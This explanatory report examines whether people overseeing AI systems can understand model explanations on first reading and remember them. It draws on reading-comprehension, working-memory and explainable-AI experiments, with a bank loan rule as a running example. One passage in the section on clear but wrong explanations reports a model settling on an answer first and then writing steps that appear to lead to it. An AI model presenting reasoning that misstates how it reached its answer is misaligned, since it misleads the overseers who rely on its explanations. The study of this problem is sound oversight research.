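# Can human overseers understand model explanations on first reading, and remember them?

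## What does it mean to understand an explanation, and to keep that understanding?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Those people need to understand the system well enough to notice a problem, and much of what they know about a particular output comes from explanations, such as a list of the factors that mattered, a written chain of reasoning, a diagram, or a report. Whether a person can understand an explanation on first reading, and still understand it weeks later, is a question about human reading and memory as much as about computers. Psychologists have studied reading and forgetting for decades, but researchers who study AI explanations have mostly tested people with the explanation still in front of them, so there is far less evidence on how much of these explanations people remember.

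An overseer is a person responsible for judging, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this job can be shared among an operator who monitors single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who follow the system's behaviour over time and a compliance officer who monitors communication between operators and developers. In its hospital example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. In this account, intervention depends on understanding, because an overseer has to recognise that action is needed as well as have the power to take it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system (European Commission, *Article 14*), but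 it does not specify how much understanding is enough.

In practice, overseers often approve work without fully understanding it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who supervise software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. The developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. When the code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the study describes one setting, but it shows that approval is poor evidence that the overseer understood the work.

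### What overseers read

A model explanation is anything a person receives as an account of a model's output or behaviour, whatever its source. The common kinds differ a good deal in length and in what the reader must do to understand them.

- A feature attribution ranks parts of the input by how strongly they influenced the output, for example by highlighting words in a document.
- A rule list states the conditions under which the model gives each answer, usually as "if" and "unless" clauses.
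- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Because traces can run to thousands of words, developers sometimes show readers a summary instead.
- An after-the-fact rationale is a justification that the model writes once it has already answered.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features of a model influenced one another and the output on one prompt. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can tie to some recognisable concept.
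- A long proof or report is a written argument for a conclusion, and the reader has to follow its steps before accepting it.

Attribution graphs are probably the furthest from ordinary reading. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the graphs for prompts of only tens of words. The slow part is grouping features into larger units that a person can name. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave that step to a language model, and its groupings were as interpretable as those of human annotators on automated measures. The study did not test people's understanding by having them read the results and answer questions, so it does not show whether the graphs became easier to understand.

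The example throughout is a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. The overseer reads: "The model refuses the loan if income is low, unless collateral is high, but collateral counts only in certain sectors and only below a set debt level." Collateral is property that the bank can take if the borrower does not repay. The overseer also has the list of sectors and the debt limit, and the model grants every loan the rule does not refuse.

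Immediate comprehension is the ability to answer questions about an explanation while looking at it or just after reading it. Durable understanding is the ability to recall the explanation later and apply it to new cases without the text. An overseer who approves one loan with the rule on her screen needs only immediate comprehension, but she has to remember the rule if she is expected to notice next month that the model has started to behave oddly.

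### Remembering the text and modelling the situation

Kintsch and Rawson's handbook chapter *Comprehension* describes how readers understand a text in stages. Readers first recognise the words and work out the grammar. They then combine word meanings into small units of meaning, called propositions, and link those that concern the same things. Finally, they organise these links under the main topics. The result is the textbase, a representation of what the text itself states.

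A textbase is enough to repeat or summarise a passage. To do more, the reader needs a situation model, a mental picture of the situation the text describes, which she builds by combining the text with what she already knows. Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a passage explaining that blood flows from the heart's upper chambers to its lower ones through valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with only a textbase could recite this and correctly report that the passage was about valves, but she could not work out what would happen if a valve failed to close, because the passage does not mention it. A reader who pictures the chambers and the one-way valves could work out that blood would flow back.

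This is why only the situation model supports new inferences. Someone who reads that a turtle sat on a log and a fish swam under it usually knows without deliberate reasoning that the turtle was above the fish, because the reader's mental picture already contains that fact. On unfamiliar subjects, Kintsch and Rawson add, the process is no longer automatic. The reader has to search her memory for relevant knowledge and connect it deliberately, and all of this has to pass through working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking.

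Experimental evidence indicates that the two kinds of memory are separate. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, analysed a study in which people read 18 short stories about familiar events such as a trip to the cinema. Readers then judged whether they had seen particular sentences before. Some sentences came word for word from the story, some were paraphrases, some were inferences that any reader would draw, and some were new. Separate groups took the test immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days and after four days. A reader who accepts a paraphrase as readily as the original has forgotten the wording, and one who accepts an inference as readily as a paraphrase no longer remembers what the text stated, though she may still know what happened.

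Memory for the wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for the textbase was strong at first and weakened with each delay, though some remained after four days. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Memory for a loan rule should not be expected to last as well, because everybody already knows how a trip to the cinema goes, and that knowledge can support memory for days. The researchers caution that rates of forgetting vary with the material and the task. The distinction between the three kinds of memory still applies, as does the warning that repeating a text is weak evidence of being able to use it.

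In the loan example, the textbase is the sentence itself, with its "unless" and its two "only"s. The situation model is the reader's picture of how the rule treats applications. Low-income applicants are refused unless they have high collateral, are in a listed sector, and have debt below the limit. A reader with that picture can work out that an applicant with a high income and very heavy debts gets the loan, though the sentence doesn't mention this case. Debt matters only as a condition on collateral, and collateral matters only when income is low. Prior knowledge can cause mistakes here. Readers who know ordinary banking expect heavy debt to count against every applicant, and may build a sensible model of lending that is wrong for this rule.

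### Four tests of the same reader

Philosophers tend to define understanding by what a person can do with it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) start from Catherine Elgin's view that understanding is a commitment to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact and lets a person draw inferences and perhaps act. They turn this into five abilities that someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system should show: to reason through the case, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. Experiments on model explanations use a narrower set of tests, four of which matter most here.

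The easiest measure to collect is a self-rating, where the overseer reads the loan rule and reports how well she understands it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did", and separately measured how much the explanations improved the same people's predictions of the system. The two results can differ because a reader with a good textbase can feel that she has understood while her situation model is incomplete (Kintsch, 1994, quoted in the notes of Andy Matuschak, who designs reading tools). The loan rule is one sentence of common words, so few readers would probably rate it as hard.

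A simulation test asks a person to predict what the model will do on a new input. If each of the four conditions in the loan rule is simply true or false, there are 16 possible applicants, of whom the rule refuses seven and accepts nine. A reader who remembers only the first clause, that low income means refusal, predicts 15 of the 16 correctly, because the rule accepts only one kind of low-income applicant. A reader who also remembers that high collateral reverses the refusal, but forgets the conditions on sector and debt, gets only 13 right, even though she remembers more of the rule. Both would look competent on a test that gave equal weight to every kind of applicant. To distinguish them from a reader who remembers the whole rule, a tester has to deliberately include many low-income applicants with high collateral, for whom the sector and debt conditions matter.

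The reader making the predictions in these studies may be a language model rather than a person, which is easy to miss. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations of three language models that answer questions about short passages. Explanations that named the most influential sentence in a fixed template raised prediction accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Reasoning traces did best, at 18 to 24 points. But the reader in this study was a language model, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely its performance tracks human understanding. Their experiment could not measure whether fluent prose would help a person.

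Searching for a planted error is closer to the overseer's real job. Suppose she receives this report: "Loan granted. The applicant's income is low, but collateral is high and the business is in a listed sector." Nothing in it contradicts the rule, but it omits the applicant's debt, without which nobody can know that the loan should have been granted. An overseer who predicts perfectly from a form listing all four facts may still pass this report, because she no longer has the form to remind her that debt matters. Barrett and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the decision-maker has to deal with a plausible but logically flawed output from an automated system, and another in which she defends the safety case without automated help. They drafted these tests for a fictional robotics company and have not yet tried them on anyone.

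The last test is unaided and takes place weeks later. The overseer writes down what she remembers of the rule and then decides some new cases. If she is like the story readers, she will have forgotten the wording and will probably remember only a gist, perhaps that poor applicants need collateral, which is how the reader who scored 13 out of 16 understood the rule. This is an inference from research on stories, and nobody has run the experiment with this rule. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose something related for AI companies, an oral examination of the people responsible for a piece of research, including research that AI wrote, in which rehearsed answers do not count. Those people may display their work during the meeting, though, so it is closer to an open-book examination than to a test of durable understanding.

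An overseer can fail one of the four tests and still pass a later one. A cautious reader may rate her own understanding as poor and then predict every case correctly. Passing one test is also weak evidence of passing the next. An overseer could feel sure on Monday, answer the easy cases on Tuesday, fail to notice the missing debt figure on Wednesday and remember only the gist by the end of the month.

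### When a clear explanation is wrong

All of this assumes that the loan rule describes what the model does, and it might not. An explanation can be legible, meaning easy to follow, and still describe the model's computation incorrectly. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives an example from a mathematics problem, where Claude's internal computation settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it. Someone who read those steps as a record of how Claude reached its answer would be misled, however well she followed them.

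This section asks whether a person can understand and remember an explanation, assuming it is worth remembering. A simulation test score depends both on whether the explanation is accurate and on whether the reader understood it. If the bank's model really decides by postcode, an overseer who has mastered the loan rule will predict its decisions badly, even though she would pass a test on the rule itself. In the *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) experiment, participants could change the inputs and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards, their predictions on new examples were only slightly better than guessing, and access to explanations had not improved them, even for a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. This result shows that the explanations did not help, but not whether readers failed to understand them or understood them and found too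 little in them to predict from.

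## How many connected ideas can a person hold in mind at once?

The number of pieces of an unfamiliar explanation that a person can hold in working memory at once depends on what counts as a piece. Psychologists have put the limit at about seven items, about four items, and four interdependent variables, using quite different tasks. These tasks tested people within seconds or minutes of seeing the material, so the results apply to immediate comprehension, not to what an overseer will remember next month.

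### From seven chunks to four

In the standard test of immediate memory, a person hears a list and repeats it back. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, asked whether the length of the list people can repeat is limited by the amount of information in it or by the number of items. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. People can repeat about seven digits, or 23 bits. If memory held a fixed amount of information, they should be able to repeat only two or three such words.

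A person can hold about five. In the experiment Miller reported, listeners heard lists read aloud at one item per second and could repeat about nine binary digits (ones and zeros) or about five one-syllable words. The span shrank as each item carried more information, but far less than it would have if memory held a fixed amount of information. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly constant number of chunks, which are groups of items that prior knowledge lets a person treat as one unit, as an English speaker does with the sounds in a word. He did not put much weight on the number seven, and suspected that its appearance in several kinds of experiment was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

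People reach seven partly through rehearsal, the silent repetition they use to keep a phone number in mind. Someone who recalls eight items may be rehearsing five of them and attending to the other three. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that prevented rehearsal and grouping, for example by having participants repeat an irrelevant word while the list appeared, or by showing more items than anyone could rehearse or group in the time. The group averages fell between three and five chunks, and individuals ranged from two to six. Similarly, *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* cites an experiment in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned to link.

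Not everyone accepts the estimate of four. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared two tasks that had produced conflicting estimates. In one, people saw a set of coloured squares and then judged whether one had changed colour. In the other, they learned to press a different key for each of nine visual features and then responded to figures that combined several features. The key-pressing task gave an estimate about one unit higher than the squares task did when the squares were shown briefly. Morra and colleagues think that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people doing the squares task use one unit of it to keep the procedure in mind. If that is right, an overseer who has to remember what she is checking for has a little less room for the explanation.

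Researchers also disagree about what people lose when they exceed the limit. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists of different lengths. As the lists grew, people made more mistakes, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and rarely one they had not seen. Oberauer concluded that capacity limits memory for which item went where, not memory for the items themselves. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and found that memory for the words was also limited in the experiment that reused a small pool of words. On either interpretation, an overloaded reader can remember the terms in an explanation but forget how they are connected. In the loan rule, she might remember that debt and sector are involved but attach them to income instead of collateral.

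### When every idea depends on the others

The parts of an explanation are usually related to one another, unlike the items in a memory test. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, argued that reasoning has its own limit, which is the number of things a person can relate in a single step. For example, to work out that Ann is taller than Carol because Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, a person has to consider all three people together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, measured a task's complexity by how many things a person must relate in a single step.

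The idea is hard to test because people break hard problems into easy ones. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, needed a problem that people could not split up, and chose statistical interactions. Suppose a graph shows that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes, freshness and flavour interact, and nobody can describe the pattern correctly by looking at freshness alone. If that difference between flavours is larger for iced cakes than for cakes without icing, all three variables interact. With two values for each variable, a graph of a three-way interaction needs eight bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32.

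The participants were 30 academics who were used to reading this kind of data. They saw bar graphs showing interactions among two to five made-up variables and had to complete sentences describing the graphs. The researchers timed them and asked how confident they were in each answer. Accuracy and confidence fell as variables were added. Participants did significantly worse on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and also took longer. On five-way interactions they did no better than guessing. Some of them said "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news account of the study.

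The experiment used only one task and 30 people, and some of the difficulty may have come from the wording of the sentences, which must get more convoluted with each added variable. It supports the claim that people fail when they have to relate five things at once and cannot split the problem up. It does not support Halford's stronger conclusion that people could not understand a world with five dimensions, since mathematicians routinely work with five-dimensional spaces by using notation that lets them handle a few variables at a time.

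What happens after the failure matters more for oversight. Halford warned in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that an overloaded worker may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and so make the wrong decision. The reader who thinks high collateral always makes up for an applicant's low income has simplified the loan rule in this way, and she may not notice because most of her predictions are still right.

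### Counting the load in the loan rule

Cognitive load theory applies these limits to teaching. John Sweller, an educational psychologist in Australia, began developing it in the 1980s. Its central idea is element interactivity, the number of parts of an idea that a person must hold in mind together to understand it. A list of 50 foreign words is long, but a student can learn each word separately, so its element interactivity is low. A grammar rule may be one sentence long but still require the student to consider the subject, tense and word order together.

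Cognitive load is the demand that a task puts on working memory. Part of it, called intrinsic load, comes from the subject itself. It rises with element interactivity, the degree to which ideas must be considered together to be understood, and falls as the learner's knowledge grows. A writer can reduce it only by leaving something out or teaching some parts beforehand. The rest, called extraneous load, comes from the way the writer presents the material. If the bank's report says "debt limit" in one paragraph and "exposure cap" in the next, the reader has to work out that they mean the same thing, without learning anything about the model.

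The theory adds the demands of the subject to those of its presentation. When the subject is simple, the reader has capacity to spare, so a clumsy presentation does little harm. When the subject is harder, the same presentation can push the total past her capacity. She then loses something, usually by forgetting one part while she works on another, and does not build a complete situation model.

To understand the loan rule, a newcomer to banking has to connect four conditions and a decision. A credit officer with years of experience in secured loans may already think of high collateral, an eligible sector and debt below the limit as one idea, which she calls "valid collateral".

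| What the reader must connect | Newcomer | Credit officer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Collateral, sector and debt | 3 | 1 ("valid collateral") |
| The decision | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

The officer's version of the rule is "refuse low incomes without valid collateral". Its two conditions give four kinds of applicant, and the model refuses one of them. The newcomer has to consider 16 kinds, and if she has only just learned what collateral is, she also has to keep its definition in mind, for a total of six elements.

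Five is more than Cowan's four and fewer than Miller's seven, so whether it is too many depends on which estimate of capacity is right. It also depends on the overseer's task. To decide one application, she can check income, collateral, sector and debt in turn, holding very little in mind at any moment. But suppose the bank is about to raise the debt limit, and she has to say which applicants the model will now accept that it used to refuse. They are the ones with low income, high collateral, a listed sector and a debt between the old limit and the new one. She has to combine all four conditions to identify them, so a reader who can process single applications without error may fail here. Counts like these are only a guide, and experiments that vary the size of machine explanations give more direct evidence.

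### How knowledge changes the count

Miller described an experiment on chunking in which the psychologist Sidney Smith taught people to translate binary digits into shorter codes. One code replaced every three digits with one, reading 101 as 5 and 000 as 0, so that 18 binary digits became six ordinary ones. After five or ten minutes of study, all the groups of participants could repeat longer strings than before, but the gain was smaller than the shorter codes should have allowed. Miller argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise people lose the next digits while they are still translating the last ones. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was automatic and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

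In an explanation, calling three conditions "valid collateral" doesn't help a newcomer until she knows the phrase well enough to use it without thinking. Until then, the label is one more thing to decode. The same probably holds for attribution graphs in which a person or a language model has grouped many features under one name. Matuschak similarly argues that in technical subjects, a sentence that combines several newly introduced terms can be impossible to absorb even if the reader has seen each one defined.

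Chess provides the best-known evidence on experts. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With around 25 pieces on the board, the master replaced about 16 at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had recognised familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and did not have a better memory in general. Later work by Fernand Gobet and Simon, which Cowan describes, found that experts remember larger chunks than weaker players do, but not more of them.

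Chunks built from long experience can grow without any obvious limit. Those a reader forms on the spot are smaller because, Cowan argues, she has to hold all their members in attention together to link them, which limits a new chunk to about four items. She can then combine these chunks into larger groups. *Hierarchical Working Memory and a New Magic Number* (Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks, 2024) models this with a network of simulated neurons and derives a maximum of 2^(*C*−1) items, where *C* is the basic capacity. With a capacity of four, the maximum is eight items, arranged as two halves of two pairs each. To recall one pair, a person needs two places for its members, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other half, which uses all four. The formula fits data on how many words people recall without error, but it models exact recall, not understanding.

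Experts can also draw on long-term memory. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that skilled people store information there as they work, and keep only a few cues for retrieving it in working memory. They called this long-term working memory. In one piece of evidence, experimenters interrupted readers in the middle of a text with an unrelated task. If the text had been in working memory, the interruption should have erased it, but the readers were only a little slower on the next sentence and understood the text as well as before. The skill does not carry over to other subjects. In a study by Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon, a student practised for more than 200 hours until he could repeat nearly 80 digits, largely by interpreting them as running times, but he could repeat only about six letters.

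So a credit officer can follow a long report on a loan model that an equally intelligent newcomer cannot, but she may lose this advantage if the report turns to the model's internal features. Her chunks can also hide their parts and how those parts relate. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study that applies Halford's approach, illustrates this with speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads her speed from a dial handles one number instead of three, but she cannot tell from the dial how the speed would change if the distance did. Similarly, the officer can apply "valid collateral" quickly and fail to notice that a report omits the applicant's debt. To answer the question about the new debt limit, she has to unpack the chunk and relate as many conditions as the newcomer, although she retrieves them more easily.

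Explanations that help a newcomer can also hinder an expert. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and Sweller followed trainees learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. At first the trainees could not understand a diagram alone and did best when written explanations were placed inside it. As they gained experience, they did better with the diagram alone. Kalyuga and colleagues later named this the expertise reversal effect. They argue that an expert who reads an explanation of something she already knows has to match it against her own knowledge, which takes up working memory for no benefit. Another explanation is that experts learn more when they have to fill in gaps themselves. Danielle McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues argued this after finding that knowledgeable readers understood a text more deeply when it left connections unstated. Either way, one explanation written for every overseer of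 the loan model will probably be too dense for some and too wordy for others.

### Objections to the theory

The most persistent criticism of cognitive load theory is that nobody can measure load directly. Researchers usually ask people to rate their mental effort, often on a nine-point scale. A high rating does not show whether the effort came from the subject or from the presentation, and people may report little effort because they have given up. The educational researcher Ton de Jong raised this objection in 2010, along with a related one about "germane" load, the theory's third type. Sweller and colleagues had introduced the term for the effort that goes into building lasting knowledge. But when students work hard, a researcher can call their effort germane if they learn a lot and extraneous if they learn little. Since she chooses the label after seeing the result, no result could count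 against the theory.

In reply, Sweller redefined the terms in 2010. Intrinsic and extraneous load now both depend on element interactivity, which a researcher can count before an experiment. Germane load is now the working memory a learner devotes to the subject itself, rather than a separate source of load. Kalyuga argued soon afterwards that the theory needs only two types. Jimmie Leppink and colleagues tried to improve the measurements with a ten-item questionnaire for statistics students, and the answers fell into three groups that matched the three types. This shows that students answer the three sets of questions differently, but not that they can correctly identify where their effort comes from.

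The redefinition resolves the circularity objection only if two researchers would count the elements in the same way. The newcomer's total for the loan rule was five, or six if she has just learned what collateral means, or about two at a time if she checks the conditions one by one. These counts are precise enough to predict that the newcomer will find the rule harder than the officer will, but not to show that either has exceeded a fixed limit. Much of the practical advice still holds because it doesn't depend on measuring load. For example, Kalyuga and colleagues compared trainees' performance with and without the written explanations, and their results would hold even if their account of the cause were wrong.

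### What paper, diagrams and re-reading relieve

Overseers can usually look things up on a screen instead of working from memory, but they can still be overloaded if the screen shows too little at once. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, calculates overload as the number of items a task needs, minus the number visible, minus working memory capacity. If a task needs eight items and a chat window shows only one, a person with a capacity of four is overloaded by three. A side panel that keeps four items in view brings the overload to zero. Reddy, the chief scientist at a company's AI laboratory, offers these numbers as illustrations and has not tested them.

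The formula is reasonable for storage. With the rule on her screen, the overseer does not have to remember the debt limit or the list of sectors, which frees working memory for reasoning. But she still has to relate the parts of an idea in her head, even when they are all written down. Halford's academics had the whole graph in front of them, so their overload by this formula was zero, yet they did no better than chance with five variables.

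A good diagram can also set the order in which a reader considers the parts. Drawing the loan rule as a tree, with income at the top, then collateral, sector and debt, lets a reader decide any application by following one branch and checking one condition at a time instead of four at once. The tree is less helpful for seeing which groups of applicants the model treats alike, because the reader has to compare branches. Layout also matters, since a reader who has to find the list of sectors in an appendix must hold the rest of the rule in mind while looking for it.

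Re-reading lets a reader recover what she has forgotten and gives her another chance to join two elements into one. A newcomer might link collateral with sector first, add debt on the next reading, and then connect the result with income, without ever holding more than three or four things in mind. This takes time, and it only works if she notices that something is missing. The participant who told Halford "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" had noticed, but a reader who has simplified the rule without realising it has no reason to return to the text. A reader who follows the rule on a third reading may still be unable to recall it later, because that depends more on spaced practice at recalling it. An overseer who looks up the rule every time she needs it may go months without forming the chunk that would make the next report easier to read.

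## What happens when explanations of a model grow?

The number of elements in an explanation only roughly indicates how hard it will be to follow. Researchers can measure the difficulty directly by timing people as they use explanations of different sizes. In the best-known experiments of this kind, people mostly still answered correctly when an explanation grew, but they needed more time, and new terms slowed them down more than extra lines did. Those explanations had at most about ten lines of rules. Diagrams of what happens inside a language model have hundreds of parts, and researchers have barely begun to test whether people understand them.

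### Lines, new terms and repeated conditions

The standard experiments are several years old. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with 900 people and a wider range of questions in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Both teams wrote rules about imaginary aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Some rules gave an alien's favourite foods in different situations, and others gave the right medicines for its symptoms. Each line listed some conditions and what followed from them, and participants could see the rules throughout.

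In the 2018 study, participants only had to check whether a recommended meal or drug was consistent with the rules. In the 2019 study, participants also predicted a suitable recommendation themselves (a simulation test) and judged whether the verdict would change if one fact about the alien changed.

The researchers varied the rules in three ways. First, they lengthened the rules from two lines to ten, with two or five items in each line's conclusion. Second, they introduced between one and five new concepts. In one example, the first line defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines used the new word. In other versions, they wrote the definition out in full each time instead of naming the concept. Third, they changed how many lines mentioned the same condition. The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer. The two figures in each cell are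 for the two topics, food and medicine.

| Change to the rules | Checking only (2018) | Three kinds of question (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | 11.8 to 15.3 faster | 7.9 to 13.0 faster |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |

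The time each new line took to absorb differed by a factor of three between the two designs, so the exact figures probably do not apply to other kinds of explanation. The order of the effects is more reliable, since in both years a new concept took longer to absorb than a new line, and repetition had little effect.

Participants were faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when they used a defined term for it. This surprised both teams, who had expected defined terms to save time by shortening the rules. A reader who meets a term like "windy" has to find its definition, check whether it applies, and then look for the lines that use it. As noted earlier, a phrase like "valid collateral" is one more thing to decode until the reader knows it well. However, every question concerned a different alien with its own rules, so participants never used a definition long enough to learn it.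 An overseer who works with the same loan model for months might well benefit from defined terms, but neither team tested this.

Accuracy hardly changed. In the 2018 study, it fell slightly as the rules got longer. In that study's medicine version, it rose slightly with more new concepts, perhaps because harder rules made people think more carefully. In the 2019 study, no change to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Both teams told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so those who found the rules hard could take longer. The teams also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 participants in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. The results therefore describe motivated readers who already knew how to use the rules. An overseer with a fixed time for each case might make more mistakes instead of taking longer.

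Participants also liked rules less when they were longer or introduced more new concepts. Lage and colleagues caution that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so participants may have been rating the delay rather than the explanation.

The kind of question mattered at least as much as the size of the rules. In the 2019 experiment on length, people took about eight or nine seconds longer to answer when the rules had ten lines instead of two. They took 14 to 21 seconds longer when asked whether the verdict would change if one fact changed than when asked for a prediction. They were also less accurate on these what-if questions and rated them about one point harder on a five-point scale. The question about raising the bank's debt limit is similar to these.

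### When there is more of the model to see

A list of rules can grow without becoming much harder to use, because readers can skip the rules that do not apply. They cannot do this with a model that calculates a number from many features, since any feature may affect the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied models of this kind that predict housing prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They varied the number of features and whether people could see inside the model, then measured how well people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it, and whether they noticed the model's mistakes.

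In Lage and colleagues' summary of the results, people predicted the model's output less accurately when they had more to read or when they could not see inside the model, even after many examples. But *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. This result is more worrying for oversight, because an overseer's main job is to notice mistakes.

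Short explanations can also have drawbacks. In a 2013 study of a recommendation system, Kulesza and colleagues found that people needed a complete explanation to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. The loan rule would be easier to read without its conditions on sector and debt, but it would be wrong about some applicants. In 2015, Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations increased clinicians' trust but also led to overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Short explanations or none prevented overreliance but reduced trust.

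In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images, first alone and then with an AI system's diagnosis. Later stages added the probability of each diagnosis, the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence around it. Some of these additions raised the clinicians' stress. High confidence scores made them trust the system more and rely on it too much, which lowered their accuracy. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more detail from the effects of practice or tiredness.

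### The same evidence in four layouts

Layout can also make an explanation harder to read, even when it adds no new information. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* with 22 general practitioners, who each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease using a conversational AI system. The system gave its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. It was highly reliable for half of the patients and made more mistakes for the other half. After every five patients, the doctors filled in standard questionnaires on mental workload and trust.

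| Layout | Accuracy | Perceived load | Trust (out of 5) | Seconds, reliable AI | Seconds, less reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 6.9 | 4.1 | 79 | 107 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 8.4 | 3.5 | 99 | 113 |
| Table | 96.8% | 7.3 | 3.0 | 85 | 91 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 7.9 | 4.2 | 87 | 96 |

The doctors found the decision tree the least demanding layout and the flowchart the most demanding, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts. This is weak evidence that layout has no effect on accuracy, because the task was too easy to show one. The doctors chose from three possible diagnoses, and the averages imply only about 31 wrong answers in 880, between six and ten for each layout. Their ratings of effort did differ, but those ratings don't measure understanding. Eight of the 22 doctors preferred highlighted text, more than preferred any other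 layout. The doctors also trusted it most, but they were no more accurate with it.

The times may matter more for oversight. The decision tree was the fastest layout when the AI was reliable. When the AI made more mistakes, the doctors took 28 seconds longer with the tree but only six seconds longer with the table. Chu and colleagues suggest that the doctors were checking the AI's advice more carefully. If so, a tree is quick to read when the reader agrees with it but slow to check when she does not. A test using only correct outputs would show the tree's speed but not this delay.

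### How people read a set of scores

Readers may also use an explanation in ways its designers did not intend. Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality. Each case had only five attributes, such as alcohol and acidity. Some students saw no explanation, some saw importance scores, which show how much each attribute mattered, and some saw attribution scores, which also show which decision each attribute favoured.

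Even with only five attributes, students who had no explanation concentrated on a few and ignored the rest. Some of those with importance scores looked for earlier cases with similar values on the most important attributes. Others worked out which decision each attribute favoured and added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes' values, which is a mistake because an attribute's importance depends on its value. All the students with attribution scores learned to add them up, usually looking only at the longest bars unless the result was close.

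The researchers then tested 335 people online. Each session had ten training cases, followed by 18 test cases with explanations and 18 without. People who had trained with either kind of score did better on the cases without explanations than people who had never seen scores. This comes close to testing what people remember, but the experiment took about 35 minutes on average, so it didn't measure what they would remember a week later. Even in that time, many who had trained with attribution scores changed their approach when the scores were no longer shown. Depending on the subject, only 32% to 65% of sessions still fitted the adding-up method. In the rest, people went back to relying on a few favourite attributes.

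Results from tests where readers could see the scores also need some caution. A reader who sees that one decision's bars are longer in total than the other's already has the model's answer, so she can do well on the test without learning anything about how the model treats alcohol or acidity.

CoAX is a computer model of these readers. For most strategies, the simulated reader stores past cases and decides a new one by comparing it with those it can still recall. A memory's influence falls with the square root of its age, so a case four times as old counts half as much, and the weakest memories are ignored. The researchers took this rate of forgetting from earlier work instead of measuring it. On cases with five attributes, the model's accuracy closely matched the participants' when averaged over groups of people.

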